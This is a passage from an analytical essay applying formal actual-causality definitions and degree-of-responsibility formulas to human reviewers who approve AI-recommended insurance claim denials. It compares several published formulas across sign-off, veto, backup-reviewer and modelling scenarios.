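| She refuses, and B stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
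| She refuses, and the colleague is unwilling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her choice is causally redundant, since the patient would have gone unpaid whatever she did. Yet her degree of responsibility is 1 on the unrestricted definition, which lets us suppose that the colleague, though willing, doesn't sign. It is 1/2 on the restricted definition, which requires us to make the colleague unwilling. Each additional backup widens the gap. If nine willing colleagues would each have signed in turn, her degree would still be 1 on the unrestricted definition but only 1/10 on the restricted one.

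Chockler and Halpern offer no general rule for deciding which settings are allowable. A willing colleague leaving a file unsigned seems less strange than a perfect shot missing, because people lose files and change their minds. But if the colleague really might have left the file unsigned, they were a less certain backup than in the model. Anyone who assigns a degree to such a reviewer needs to state which settings they allowed.

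### The degree under the modified definition

The formula cannot distinguish degrees of responsibility under the modified definition that Halpern proposed in 2015. That definition lets us freeze other variables but never give them new values, so k is 0 for every cause and the formula always returns 1. For example, it returns 1 both for the joint cause of the dry forest fire and for each cause of the wet one.

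One repair is to count the events in the joint cause and the frozen variables instead. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, take this approach. Audita is a method for tracing an accident to particular members of a group of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. If X is a minimal cause and W is the set of variables frozen to reveal it, the grade is

ρ = 1/(|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of variables in the two sets. Each party receives the highest grade of any minimal cause in which it took part. Du and Chen write that this recovers the classical degree, 1/(k + 1). They also warn that the grades need not sum to one, because each is a degree of responsibility for the outcome and "not a share of it".

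Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) disagree in *HANSARD*, a design for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents. They also use the modified definition but conclude that the classical degree is inapplicable, because it counts variables with non-actual values and there are none. They report only |W|, the number of agents whose inaction we must hold fixed before the outcome depends on the suspected cause. They call this number the compensation-set size and say explicitly that it is not a degree of responsibility.

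Halpern seems to have had his own reservations about how much any such formula can do. He titled a section of his chapter on the subject in *Actual Causality* (2016) "A Naive Definition of Responsibility".

### Testing the two claims

Cases of overdetermination support Du and Chen. In the 11–0 election, any six votes form a minimal cause under the modified definition, because switching six votes changes the winner and switching five does not. No variables need to be frozen, so ρ = 1/6, which is also the classical degree. In the dry forest, the lightning and the match are the two parts of a joint cause, and each gets 1/2 under either formula.

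The agreement holds for all monotone models, which Du and Chen define as models where removing an event can never make another event happen. Suppose that in such a model the outcome disappears when we remove X and freeze W at its actual values. Removing X can only remove other events or leave them unchanged, so freezing W can only help preserve the outcome. If the outcome disappears with W frozen, it would also disappear without freezing W. The frozen variables are therefore unnecessary, and the grade is 1/|X|. A minimal cause of k + 1 events then corresponds to one event and a contingency that undoes the other k.

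The compensation-set size is of little use when either of two commands is enough for a harm. Neither command is a cause by itself on the modified definition, so neither has a compensation-set size. The two together are a cause with |W| = 0, but an ordinary but-for cause also has |W| = 0. Sardianos and colleagues use a separate statistic, their synergy residual, to detect this pattern.

Du and Chen's claim is less secure in cases of preemption. The better model of Suzy and Billy is not monotone, because removing Suzy's throw makes Billy's rock hit the bottle. Her throw is a cause by itself, but only if we hold BH fixed, so ρ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The unrestricted classical degree is 1, and it matches ρ only if we limit it to allowable settings. Du and Chen argue for the correspondence only in monotone models in their supplement, although they state it without that limit in their main text.

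In practice, Audita avoids the conflict by removing any command whose effect never reached the outcome before it grades. Removing Billy's throw reduces the model to BS = ST and gives Suzy a grade of 1. This matches the unrestricted classical degree, but the model no longer includes the fact that the bottle would have broken anyway, which is the fact in dispute when a reviewer has a backup.

The size of the compensation set is more informative about backups. It is 1 for Suzy and 9 for the reviewer with willing colleagues, because we must withhold all nine colleagues' signatures.

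The classical degree and Audita's grade also differ for the lamp with three switches. On the original definition, switch A's position is a cause once we move one other switch, so its degree is 1/2. On the modified definition, it is not even part of a cause, so its grade is 0.

| | Classical degree, 1/(k + 1) | Audita's formula, 1/(\|X\| + \|W\|) | HANSARD's \|W\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet forest, either event | 1 | 1 | 0 |
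| Dry forest, either event | 1/2 | 1/2 | none alone; 0 for the pair |
| One vote in an 11–0 election | 1/6 | 1/6 | none alone; 0 for six votes |
| Suzy's throw, better model | 1, or 1/2 with allowable settings | 1/2, or 1 after removing Billy's throw | 1 |
| Switch A of the lamp | 1/2 | 0 | none |

Sardianos and colleagues are therefore right that the old formula no longer distinguishes between causes, but this doesn't rule out a different formula that often gives the same numbers, and Du and Chen have one for monotone models. Where a reviewer and a system are each sufficient for a harm, an expert gets the same result from the classical degree and Audita's grade. Where a colleague would have stepped in, the same approval can receive 1 or 1/2 depending on which is used, and an expert for either side could cite a published method.

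A third formula appears in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), which Chockler co-wrote. The paper, on machines such as self-driving cars, defines the degree as 1 divided by the size of a minimal necessary set. If "necessary" means that changing the whole set changes the outcome, the lightning and the match in the dry forest each get 1/2. But the paper's definition requires that changing any one variable in the set be enough to change the outcome. Read literally, that gives both events 0, as the but-for test does.

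The classical degree is also hard to compute. Chockler and Halpern proved that the problem is complete for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of queries to a Σ₂ᴾ oracle. Du and Chen's exhaustive search for their own grade of responsibility took 0.92 seconds with eight interacting candidates and 62 seconds with fourteen. Elimelech and colleagues approximate their version by sampling.

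### Intentions and alternatives

Chockler and Halpern's decision to leave out intentions and alternative actions matters even when the arithmetic is simple. In their version of an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer, a child pokes at the trigger of a gun out of curiosity and the child's father is killed. The child has degree of responsibility 1. Their separate degree of blame takes the child's beliefs into account and could be 0. They add that capturing intention properly would require a more detailed model of motivation and preferences.

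*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) later defined blameworthiness and intention using a probability distribution over causal models and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The formula 1/(k + 1) includes neither, so a doctor who signs a wrongful denial after misreading the file gets the same degree of responsibility as one who signs it to improve a monthly score. The formula also compares signing with refusing without accounting for what the doctor would have lost by refusing, or whether she could have helped the patient in some other way.

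## What an approval contributes under five arrangements

How far a reviewer's approval caused a harm depends on what the process would have done without it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use this to sort the roles people play around automated systems. A person is a "gate" if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution, and a "switch" if it runs by default and they can only stop it or change its result. The usual terms are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but people use them loosely. In computer science, "in the loop" can describe someone who labels training examples for a learning system, or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

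The same person can be both a gate and a switch. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, but sets its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. In emergency braking, the driver plays no part at the time, because the car brakes before anyone could step in.

A required signature is a gate even if the signer gives it no thought. Baum and Laux don't regard such a signer as an overseer, because overseeing takes preparation and a real ability to intervene. Their distinction, like the structural equations, concerns only the person's place in the causal chain.

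When sign-off is required, a denial goes out only if the reviewer approves it, and when there is a veto window, it goes out unless she blocks it. In at least three other arrangements, the denial would go out even if she refused. In all five cases below, the system wrongly recommends a denial (R = 1) and a wrongful denial follows (Y = 1). As before, R stands for everything the developer contributed.

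We apply three tests to each case: the but-for test, the original definition with the degree 1/(k + 1), and the modified definition with its own degree. The modified definition needs a separate formula partly because, as Aleksandrowicz and colleagues point out, the 2004 degree assumes that every cause is a single event. We use the formula from *Audita*, 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of events in the cause and |W| is the number of variables held at their actual values. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, 2017) had already used this formula to grade the members of a team whose plan had failed. An event that is not part of any cause has degree 0. The updated definition gives the same results as the original in all five arrangements.

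### Required sign-off

Here Y = min(R, H), so the approval and the recommendation are both but-for causes. Each therefore satisfies AC2 with W empty under both the original and modified definitions, and each satisfies AC3 because a single event has no smaller part. We don't need to change or freeze any other variable, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/(0 + 1) = 1 under the original definition and 1/(1 + 0) = 1 under the modified one.

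These degrees don't change if the reviewer always agrees with the system, because the recommendation and her approval are both still but-for causes. Neither the reviewer nor her employer can use her record of agreement to show that her approval made no difference.

Adding more required approvals doesn't reduce anyone's degree of responsibility. If three doctors must all sign, then Y = min(R, H₁, H₂, H₃). Any one of them could have stopped the denial, so each has a degree of 1, as does the recommendation. A company can dilute responsibility by adding people only if each of them is sufficient for the harm.

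### A veto window

Under a veto window, the system sends the denial unless the reviewer stops it in time. The two arrangements differ only in what happens when she does nothing.

| What the reviewer does | Required sign-off | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the denial | Denial | Denial |
| Does nothing | No denial | Denial |
| Refuses or vetoes | No denial | No denial |

For required sign-off, two values of H are enough, because doing nothing has the same effect as refusing. For the veto window we need three. Let H = 0 if she does nothing, 1 if she confirms and 2 if she vetoes. Then Y = 1 if R = 1 and H is not 2, and otherwise Y = 0.

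Suppose she does nothing and the denial goes out. Setting H to 2 gives Y = 0 with W empty, so her inaction is a but-for cause. Her inaction and the recommendation each have degree 1 on both definitions. If she had confirmed the denial instead, her confirmation would also have degree 1.

If the model lists only "confirm" and "do nothing" as her options, the equation for Y becomes Y = R, and her choice has no effect. On the original definition, AC2(a) requires a contingency in which the denial doesn't occur, which is possible only if we set R to 0. But with R at 0, the denial doesn't occur even when H keeps its actual value, so AC2(b) fails. On the modified definition, R must stay at 1 if we test H alone, so Y remains 1. Setting both R and H to 0 prevents the denial, but so does changing R alone, so the pair fails AC3. Her degree is 0 on both definitions, while the recommendation's degree is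 still 1.

So a single missing entry in a list of options moves the reviewer's degree of responsibility from 1 to 0. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use a homeowner's stuck front door to explain how to choose such lists. A normal push won't open the door, but a solid push will. If we care only about whether the door opens, a variable with two values, "solid push" and "no solid push", is enough. If the house also has an alarm that any push sets off, two values are too few, because "no solid push" covers both a normal push, which sets off the alarm, and no push, which doesn't.

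The same reasoning applies to the veto window. If H = 0 means "does not confirm", it covers both inaction and a veto, which have opposite effects on the patient. We then can't calculate Y from R and H, so we have to split the value in two. The shorter list is correct only if the reviewer had no veto. The driver during emergency braking has none, and neither does an auditor who looks at denials after they have gone out. A doctor with ten seconds to veto fifty denials comes close, although she could still veto all fifty unread.

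Baum and Laux seem to disagree. They write that if a process doesn't require a person's endorsement, watching and choosing not to intervene "makes no causal difference to the token output", meaning the particular decision. This is true if we compare a reviewer who watches with one who is absent, since the denial goes out either way. They add that her watching still matters because she would have stopped a defective output. But if the output was defective and she let it through, the more relevant comparison is with a veto, because the patient wants to know what would have happened if she had used that power.

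However, listing the veto has the awkward consequence that if ten people could each have vetoed the denial and none did, each gets a degree of 1, because any one veto would have been enough. The ten might include an administrator who could have shut down the server. Halpern and Hitchcock's general remedy is to consider only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened. Shutting down a server over one claim is hardly normal, so this would exclude the administrator. Whether it also excludes the reviewer depends on whether "normal" refers to moral obligations or to statistics. Halpern and Hitchcock allow both senses, which can conflict here because the reviewer's job may require a veto that she has never cast.

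### Two independent routes

In the third arrangement, the insurer rejects any claim that the program marks or a doctor denies, so Y = max(R, H). The doctor independently reaches the wrong conclusion. As in the dry forest, neither event passes the but-for test, and each has a degree of 1/2. On the original definition, one other variable has to change, which gives 1/(1 + 1). On the modified definition, the two events together form a cause with no variables frozen, which gives 1/(2 + 0).

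Whether an office falls under this arrangement can depend on which mistake it makes. Alechina and colleagues consider a plan that succeeds only if a team completes two tasks. If the team leaves one task undone, that omission alone is the cause of the failure. If it leaves both undone, the two omissions together are a cause, and with n tasks undone, each omission has a degree of 1/n. Similarly, suppose a bank lends only if both its system and its loan officer approve. If both wrongly approve a loan, each approval has a degree of 1, as under required sign-off. If both wrongly refuse a sound applicant, either refusal would have been enough, so each has a degree of 1/2.

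The degree of 1/2 is also open to manipulation. Suppose the developer's software transmits each denial through two separate channels, either of which is sufficient, and we give each channel its own variable: Y = max(R₁, R₂, H). There are now three sufficient events, so each gets 1/3, and the developer appears less responsible because its software sent the same denial twice. To prevent this, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, propose measures under which an agent can't lower its own degree by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. In the insurance case, a simpler protection is to let a single variable R, for the developer's decision, determine both channels. The cause then consists of R and H, and each gets 1/2 again.

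### A reviewer who copies the system

The fourth arrangement keeps the equation Y = max(R, H), but the reviewer does whatever the system recommends, so H = R. The recommendation is therefore a but-for cause, and its degree of responsibility is 1 on both definitions.

The approval still fails the but-for test, but it is a cause under the original definition. We put R in W, set it to 0 and vary H directly. The denial occurs if H is 1 and doesn't if H is 0, so both parts of AC2 hold. H would normally have followed R, but the intervention on H overrides that equation. We had to change one other variable, R, so her degree is 1/2, as it was when she decided independently.

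On the modified definition her degree is 0. Her approval alone is not a cause, because holding R at its actual value of 1 guarantees the denial. Setting both R and H to 0 prevents the denial, but here setting R alone to 0 would also prevent it. The pair therefore fails AC3, and her approval is not part of any cause.

This result has some merit, since the approval existed only because of the recommendation and added nothing to a denial that was going out anyway. But it also gives a doctor who examines a file and makes an honest mistake a degree of 1/2, while one who copies the same mistake from the screen gets 0. If an employer or a court used the modified degree to set penalties, reviewers would have an incentive to copy the recommendation instead of examining the file.

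The reviewer's degree of 0 also depends on how much detail the model includes. Suppose we add a variable D for the program's mark arriving in the payment system, with D = R and Y = max(D, H). The insurer's process is unchanged, because the mark must always have reached the payment system somehow. Setting both D and H to 0 prevents the denial, but setting only one to 0 does not, because the remaining mark or approval is enough for a denial. D and H together are therefore a cause on the modified definition, and the reviewer's degree is 1/2 again. AC3 doesn't rule out the pair, because R, although a cause by itself, is not part of it.

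Halpern uses a model with exactly this structure to argue against a rival definition by Hitchcock, which tests one causal path at a time and holds everything off that path fixed. When we test the path through the payment system, we hold the doctor's approval at 1, so changing R has no effect. When we test the path through the doctor, we hold the mark at 1, so changing R again has no effect. Under Hitchcock's definition, the recommendation is therefore not a cause of the harm, even though it controls both paths and the harm would not have happened without it. All three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition avoid this mistake because they let both paths change at once.

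A reviewer who copies the system can be hard to tell from one who would deny every claim regardless. The developer's degree of responsibility is 1 if the reviewer copies the system, but 1/2 if she would deny every claim, which is the third arrangement. If the doctor sees only files the program has marked for denial, the two kinds of reviewer produce identical records. To distinguish them, the insurer would have to show the doctor some files without a recommendation, or with the opposite one, and see what she does.

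### A second reviewer in reserve

In the fifth arrangement the insurer requires a signature, but not from anyone in particular, and a willing colleague stands behind the first reviewer. C again represents the colleague's readiness to approve and B their actual approval. With the recommendation added, the equations are:

B = min(C, 1 − H)

Y = min(R, max(H, B))

In the actual context, R, H and C are 1 and B is 0, because the first reviewer has signed and the colleague never sees the file. Neither reviewer alone meets Baum and Laux's definition of a gate, because the process can reach a denial with only one of them, but the two together meet it.

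Adding the recommendation doesn't change the first reviewer's earlier results. Her approval still fails the but-for test, and on the original definition her degree is 1 if we freeze B at 0, or 1/2 if we have to make the colleague unwilling instead. On the modified definition, her approval is a cause by itself when we freeze B at 0, but the formula also counts the frozen variable, so her degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

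*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) presents the classical degree with another way of counting k, as the size of the smallest W that works, whether or not its variables have changed. Since B has to be in W, her degree is 1/2 without any restriction on freezing. The paper still uses the formula 1/(k + 1) and cites Chockler and Halpern for it, so an expert who reports "the classical degree" for such a reviewer could mean either number.

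The colleague's degree of responsibility is 0. Their approval never happened, so it fails AC1 and can't be a cause. Their readiness was real, but on the original definition it fails AC2(b), as Billy's throw does, because there is no denial when H is 0 and B is returned to its actual value of 0. On the modified definition, readiness alone is not a cause, and the pair of H and C is not minimal because H already satisfies AC2 with B frozen. The recommendation is a but-for cause with a degree of 1 throughout, because neither doctor can complete a denial that the system has not recommended.

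If the first reviewer had refused, the positions would have been reversed, and the colleague's readiness to sign would have been a but-for cause with a degree of 1. Two doctors with the same disposition to sign can therefore receive degrees of 1 and 0 because the file reached one of them first. That is reasonable for a measure of what each doctor did, but it would be a poor guide to which of them needs retraining.

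### Is it fair to freeze the colleague?

The first reviewer's degree of 1 depends on a situation in which she refuses and her colleague is ready to sign but doesn't. Triantafyllou and colleagues object in general terms to this kind of reasoning. They argue that existing definitions don't fully account for how people and machines acting in sequence base their decisions partly on what others have done. Here, the colleague's rule is to sign whatever the first reviewer refuses, and freezing B ignores that rule in the only case where it applies.

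They tested how often the problem arises by simulating a card game, Goofspiel, in which the players took up to 12 actions in total. In most games, the modified definition failed to respect these dependencies for at least two actions, and the but-for test failed for at least three. Correcting for this and a second defect changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. Card players respond to each other far more than two doctors with a shared queue do, so we can't use these figures to estimate the size of the effect in claims review. The results do suggest that going back to the but-for test wouldn't solve the problem.

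Halpern and Pearl offer a possible answer in discussing another case, where two fires are advancing on a house and the first burns it down before the second arrives. They observe that the loss depends on the first fire under the contingency that firefighters reach the house after the first fire arrives but before the second does. We could read the frozen variable in the same way. The colleague doesn't sign because something stops the file between the first refusal and the second signature, such as a manager who asks why a doctor turned it down. How far-fetched this is depends on the office. If the software passes the file on within a second, there is little time for anything to stop it.

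An example that Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall raises a harder objection. An engineer flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have anyway. Hardly anyone would say that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive. But if the model has a separate variable for the train taking each track, the flip is a cause on all three versions, because we can freeze the left-hand variable at 0. The reviewer's case has the same equations when a colleague is always ready to sign instead. Her signature corresponds to one track and the colleague's to the other. Anyone who thinks that she caused the denial but the engineer did not cause the arrival must rely on something that the equations leave out.

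Halpern responds by appealing to normality, arguing that it is less normal for the train to avoid the left-hand track when the switch points to it than for things to happen as they did. If we accept this for the train, we should probably also exclude the case in which a ready colleague doesn't sign. On the original definition, the first reviewer then still gets 1/2 and the colleague still gets 0. On the modified definition, the first reviewer's approval is no longer a cause by itself, so the pair of H and C becomes minimal. Setting both to 0 prevents the denial, so the doctor who signed the file and the colleague who never touched it each get 1/2.

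This is less absurd than it looks, since the colleague's readiness would have made a refusal useless. But it removes the distinction between the person who acted and the person who would have acted, and the extra variables in the story of Suzy and Billy were introduced to make that distinction. Freezing preserves it but relies on an unlikely contingency. That seems acceptable for a claim about who denied this patient. The second answer is more informative about why no doctor in the office could have saved the patient by refusing.

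### The results side by side

In the table, "without freezing" means that we exclude the case in which a ready colleague leaves a refused file unsigned.

| Arrangement | Whose contribution | But-for test | Original definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Required sign-off | Reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | System | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Veto window, "veto" listed | Reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
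| | System | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Veto window, "veto" not listed | Reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | System | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Two independent routes | Reviewer | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | System | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4. Reviewer copies the system | Reviewer | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| | System | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Second reviewer in reserve | First reviewer | 0 | 1; 1/2 without freezing | 1/2 |
| | Second reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0; 1/2 without freezing |
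| | System | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 0 in the but-for column means that the reviewer's choice is causally redundant, yet her degree of causal responsibility in those rows ranges from 0 to 1. "It would have happened anyway" can mean that she had no way to intervene, that the system was sufficient without her, or that someone else was waiting to sign. A reviewer who offers it as a defence needs to say which she means. Whether it excuses her also depends on what she knew at the time.

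The developer has much less room to argue, because the system's degree is 1 in every arrangement except the third, where the reviewer would have made the same mistake without a recommendation. Putting a human between the system and the patient doesn't lower the developer's degree if that human is a gate, a switch, a copyist or one of several willing signers. These degrees are not shares, so splitting a bill between the two parties requires a rule whose shares add up to a fixed total, such as the Shapley value.

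The choice between the original and modified definitions matters only in the fourth and fifth arrangements. If a colleague at Cigna would have signed any batch that the first doctor refused, the first doctor's signature has a degree of responsibility of 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the test.

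## How the choice of model changes the answer

Two experts who agree on what happened and on the definition of a cause can still calculate different degrees of responsibility for the same reviewer, because they may model the case differently. Each has to decide how many variables to use for the developer's software, which harm to explain, how far back to trace its causes, and which alternatives to the actual events to treat as relevant.

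### One program or three modules

Suppose an insurer rejects any claim that its program marks or a doctor denies, and the program contains three independent modules. One compares the procedure with the diagnosis, one looks for missing paperwork, and one looks for duplicate bills. All three wrongly mark the same claim, and the doctor independently denies it. If each module has its own variable, then

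Y = max(R₁, R₂, R₃, H)

Each of the four events is sufficient for the outcome, so the doctor's degree is 1/4 under both the original and modified definitions. If a single variable R stands for the whole program, her degree is 1/2, even though she makes the same mistake about the same file in both models.

We could grade parties instead of variables. Triantafyllou and colleagues state a rule that does this, based on the work of Alechina, Halpern and Logan on failed team plans. For a cause and the contingency that reveals it, k is the number of variables in the two combined. A party that owns m of the variables in the cause scores m/k, and its degree is its highest score over all causes. The developer owns three of the four events here, so it gets 3/4 and the doctor gets 1/4. The developer's degree now rises when it adds modules, but the doctor's still falls, and would be 1/10 with nine modules.

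*Audita* also gives each party its highest grade, but that grade is 1/(|X| + |W|) regardless of how many of the events belong to the party. The developer and the doctor therefore get 1/4 each. Du and Chen write that a party can't change its grade by dividing its output into more messages, but their proof covers only messages that work jointly, so it doesn't apply when each module is sufficient by itself. It does apply if the program marks a claim only when all three modules agree, which makes Y = max(min(R₁, R₂, R₃), H). Switching off one module then disables the program, so one module and the doctor form a cause, and each party gets 1/2.

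| Model of the program | Rule | Doctor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | Either | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three modules, all needed | Either | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three modules, each sufficient | *Audita* | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Three modules, each sufficient | m/k | 1/4 | 3/4 |

As with the duplicate channels, we can restore the doctor's degree of responsibility to 1/2 by using one variable, the developer's decision, to control all three modules. This model is reasonable if one company released the modules together. If three companies had each sold the insurer a module, each could have withheld its own, and it would be fair to count four contributors.

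Halpern and Hitchcock rule out some ways of adding variables by requiring that different variables not stand for logically related events. Martha saying "hello" and Martha saying it loudly are related in this way, because no intervention could produce the second without the first. An expert therefore can't count "the program recommended denial" and "the program recommended denial with high confidence" as two events. But the three modules satisfy the rule, since an engineer could switch off any one of them and leave the others running.

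### One denial or twenty

Now suppose the insurer requires a reviewer to sign each denial. The developer releases a system that wrongly recommends denying 20 claims, and a different reviewer signs each denial. Let R = 1 if the developer releases the system, Hᵢ = 1 if a reviewer signs the denial of claim i, and Yᵢ = 1 if claim i is denied, so that Yᵢ = min(R, Hᵢ). Each signature is a but-for cause of the denial it authorised, so its degree of responsibility for that denial is 1.

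A regulator might instead ask why the insurer issued at least one wrongful denial. That outcome depends on a particular reviewer only if the other 19 refuse, so her degree of responsibility is 1/(19 + 1) = 1/20. More generally, the outcome "at least n wrongful denials" depends on her only if 20 − n of the other reviewers refuse, so each approval has degree 1/(21 − n).

| Outcome | Other approvals to change | Degree of the approval | Degree of the release |
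|---|---|---|---|
| The denial that the reviewer signed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All 20 wrongful denials | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At least 10 wrongful denials | 10 | 1/11 | 1 |
| At least one wrongful denial | 19 | 1/20 | 1 |

The release has degree 1 throughout because a single variable controls all 20 claims. If each recommendation had its own variable, each recommendation would also have degree 1/20 for "at least one wrongful denial". So the contrast between developer and reviewers in the last row comes partly from treating the release as one decision and the approvals as 20.

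The same problem arises if one doctor signs all 20 denials. If she signs them with a single click, as Cigna's doctors could with batches of 50, one variable can represent all the approvals, and her degree of responsibility for "at least one wrongful denial" is 1. If she clicks 20 times, the 20 approvals together form a cause. The m/k rule then gives her 20/20 = 1, but *Audita* gives her 1/20. The m/k rule does better here, since it would be strange for her to be less responsible because she clicked 20 times instead of once.

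In *Audita*, the system's operator specifies the outcome, which can be any condition on the recorded events. An operator that employs the reviewers could lower their degrees of responsibility by choosing a broad outcome.

Whether an approval passes the but-for test can also depend on how the harm is described. Suppose a reviewer approves a denial on Monday, and a colleague would have approved it on Tuesday if the reviewer had refused. The reviewer's approval is a but-for cause of the patient being denied on Monday, but not of the patient being denied at all. Halpern finds the same pattern in the story of the sick patient, where Monday's treatment causes him to be well on both Tuesday and Wednesday but doesn't cause him to be alive.

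A one-day delay might matter to a patient who needs urgent surgery, but hardly to one disputing a $350 bill. An expert could also define the outcome as narrowly as "denied over this doctor's signature", which would make the doctor a but-for cause by definition. Halpern and Pearl thought a similar choice, using a separate value for "shattered by Suzy's rock", bordered on cheating.

### The choice that made the reviewer redundant

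A factor can count as a cause only if it has its own variable in the model. As Halpern points out, we can't use a model without a variable for smoking to show that smoking caused someone's lung cancer. In the insurance model, the workload and the monthly scorecard were part of the background variable U₂, so neither could count as a cause of a denial, however strongly it influenced the doctors. To assess what the employer did, we have to move its choices out of the background and give them their own variables.

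Under required sign-off, we can add the employer's scorecard to the model. Let S = 1 if the employer scores doctors on speed, and suppose that without the scorecard this doctor would have opened the file and refused. Then H = S and Y = min(R, H). The scorecard, the approval and the recommendation are each but-for causes with degree 1, so adding the employer doesn't lower the doctor's degree.

The employer may also have decided that either the program or a doctor could deny a claim alone. Let A = 1 for that policy and A = 0 for one that requires both. Then Y = max(R, H) when A = 1, and Y = min(R, H) when A = 0, so a claim is denied exactly when at least two of A, R and H are 1. In the actual case, all three are 1. Changing one of them to 0 does not prevent the denial, but changing any two does. The policy, the recommendation and the doctor's decision each have degree 1/2 on both definitions.

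The result is more awkward when the employer arranges for a colleague to sign whatever the first reviewer refuses. Let A = 1 if refused files go to a willing colleague and A = 0 if a refusal is final. Then B = min(A, 1 − H) and Y = min(R, max(H, B)). The first reviewer approves, so the colleague never sees the file. The employer's policy has the same role in these equations as the colleague's readiness had in the earlier model. The policy's degree of responsibility is 0 on both definitions, or 1/2 on the modified one if we exclude the case where a ready colleague leaves the file unsigned.

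| Employer's choice | Alternative | Degree for this denial |
|---|---|---|
| Score doctors on speed | No score, and this doctor refuses | 1 |
| Let either the program or a doctor deny | Require both | 1/2 |
| Send refused files to a willing colleague | Treat a refusal as final | 0 |

So the employer can make a refusal useless and still have a degree of 0 for the denial. This is correct in the narrow sense that nobody used the backup, but it leaves out the policy's effect on the reviewer. We can capture that effect with a second outcome, P, which equals 1 if her refusal would have stopped the denial, so that P = 1 − A. The policy is a but-for cause of P = 0, so its degree of responsibility for her loss of control is 1.

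Du and Chen use a similar two-step method for the opposite problem, in which some parties arrange for an innocent party's action to be decisive. They treat the fact that the action was decisive as an outcome and look for its causes. An expert who reports only what caused the denial would miss both kinds of manoeuvre.

Once upstream choices are in the model, there is no obvious place to stop adding them. In a chain where each step is necessary for the next, every step has degree 1. Halpern and Hitchcock can exclude some absurd candidates by arguing that Jones's birth is not a cause of his death just before his 80th birthday in a model where he either died then or lived on, because both require that he was born. Similarly, denying or paying a claim requires the insurer to exist, so its founding can't be a cause of the denial. But neither outcome requires the decision to buy the software, or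 to employ six doctors instead of twelve, so this argument doesn't exclude those decisions.

### What counts as normal

We can narrow the list of causes with Halpern and Hitchcock's rule that a contingency must be at least as normal as what actually happened. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) applies the rule to "worlds", each of which assigns a value to every model variable, and ranks the remaining causes by how normal their most normal witness is. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens, to what morality, the law or a company's policy requires, or to how a machine or an organ is supposed to work.

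An experiment by the philosophers Knobe and Fraser illustrates the ranking. A receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. Department policy allows assistants to take pens but not professors. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. The problem occurs only if both take pens, which is the same min equation as in required sign-off, so both actions are but-for causes with degree 1. The professor's action is the better cause because the world in which the professor obeys the policy is more normal than the one in which the assistant passes up a permitted pen.

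The ranking also keeps omissions by people who had no particular reason to act from counting as causes. In one example, none of 100 doctors treats a sick patient, though any of them could have. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that doctors typically treat only the patients assigned to them, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. If ten people could each have vetoed a denial, the same ranking would single out the reviewer on duty.

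That example is easy because the assigned doctor's duty and the usual practice agree. They conflict in an office where careless approval has become usual. In the required sign-off case, R = H = Y = 1. To show that the approval is a cause, we need the world in which the system recommends the denial and the doctor refuses. If we rank worlds by her duty, that world is more normal than what happened, and her degree is 1. If we rank them by frequency in an office where doctors approve nearly everything, that world is less normal, so we have to exclude it and her degree drops to 0. The recommendation keeps its degree of 1 if the system is usually right, because a world without the wrong recommendation is then more normal on either ranking.

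Her degree of responsibility is also 0 if we decline to say which standard matters more. The 2013 account allows this because two worlds can be incomparable, whereas Halpern's 2008 version ranked every world on a single scale. A witness must be at least as normal as the actual world, and a world that can't be compared with the actual one doesn't meet that condition. Anyone who thinks that a careless approval caused the harm therefore has to argue that duty outweighs habit, while someone defending her only has to show that the two can't be compared.

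Jonathan Livengood raised this problem with Halpern and Hitchcock, using the example of a neighbour who agrees to water someone's flowers but is known to be unreliable. The question is whether his reputation for negligence protects him from responsibility if nobody expected him to do it. Halpern and Hitchcock suspected that he might be no less morally culpable, but that people might see him as less of a cause because the homeowner chose him. In the insurance case, the employer who kept a hurried reviewer on the job corresponds to the homeowner. They leave the question open and say it requires both experiments and moral argument.

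The hunch makes sense if we name causes to find out what to change, a view of causal judgement that Halpern and Hitchcock mention with some sympathy. Replacing one doctor achieves little if every other doctor in the office also approves recommendations in a second. The hunch makes less sense if the purpose is to decide whether this doctor contributed to this denial. Then it seems better to leave carelessness out of the causal calculation and report it separately, as Du and Chen do with their findings on breach of duty. The careless reviewer keeps her degree of 1 under required sign-off, and how far her colleagues' habits excuse her is a separate question.

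Even when causation and culpability are assessed separately, the finding on culpability depends on the chosen standard of duty. When Du and Chen kept the facts fixed and varied only that standard, the causal degrees stayed the same, but the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

### Reviewers who react to what they see

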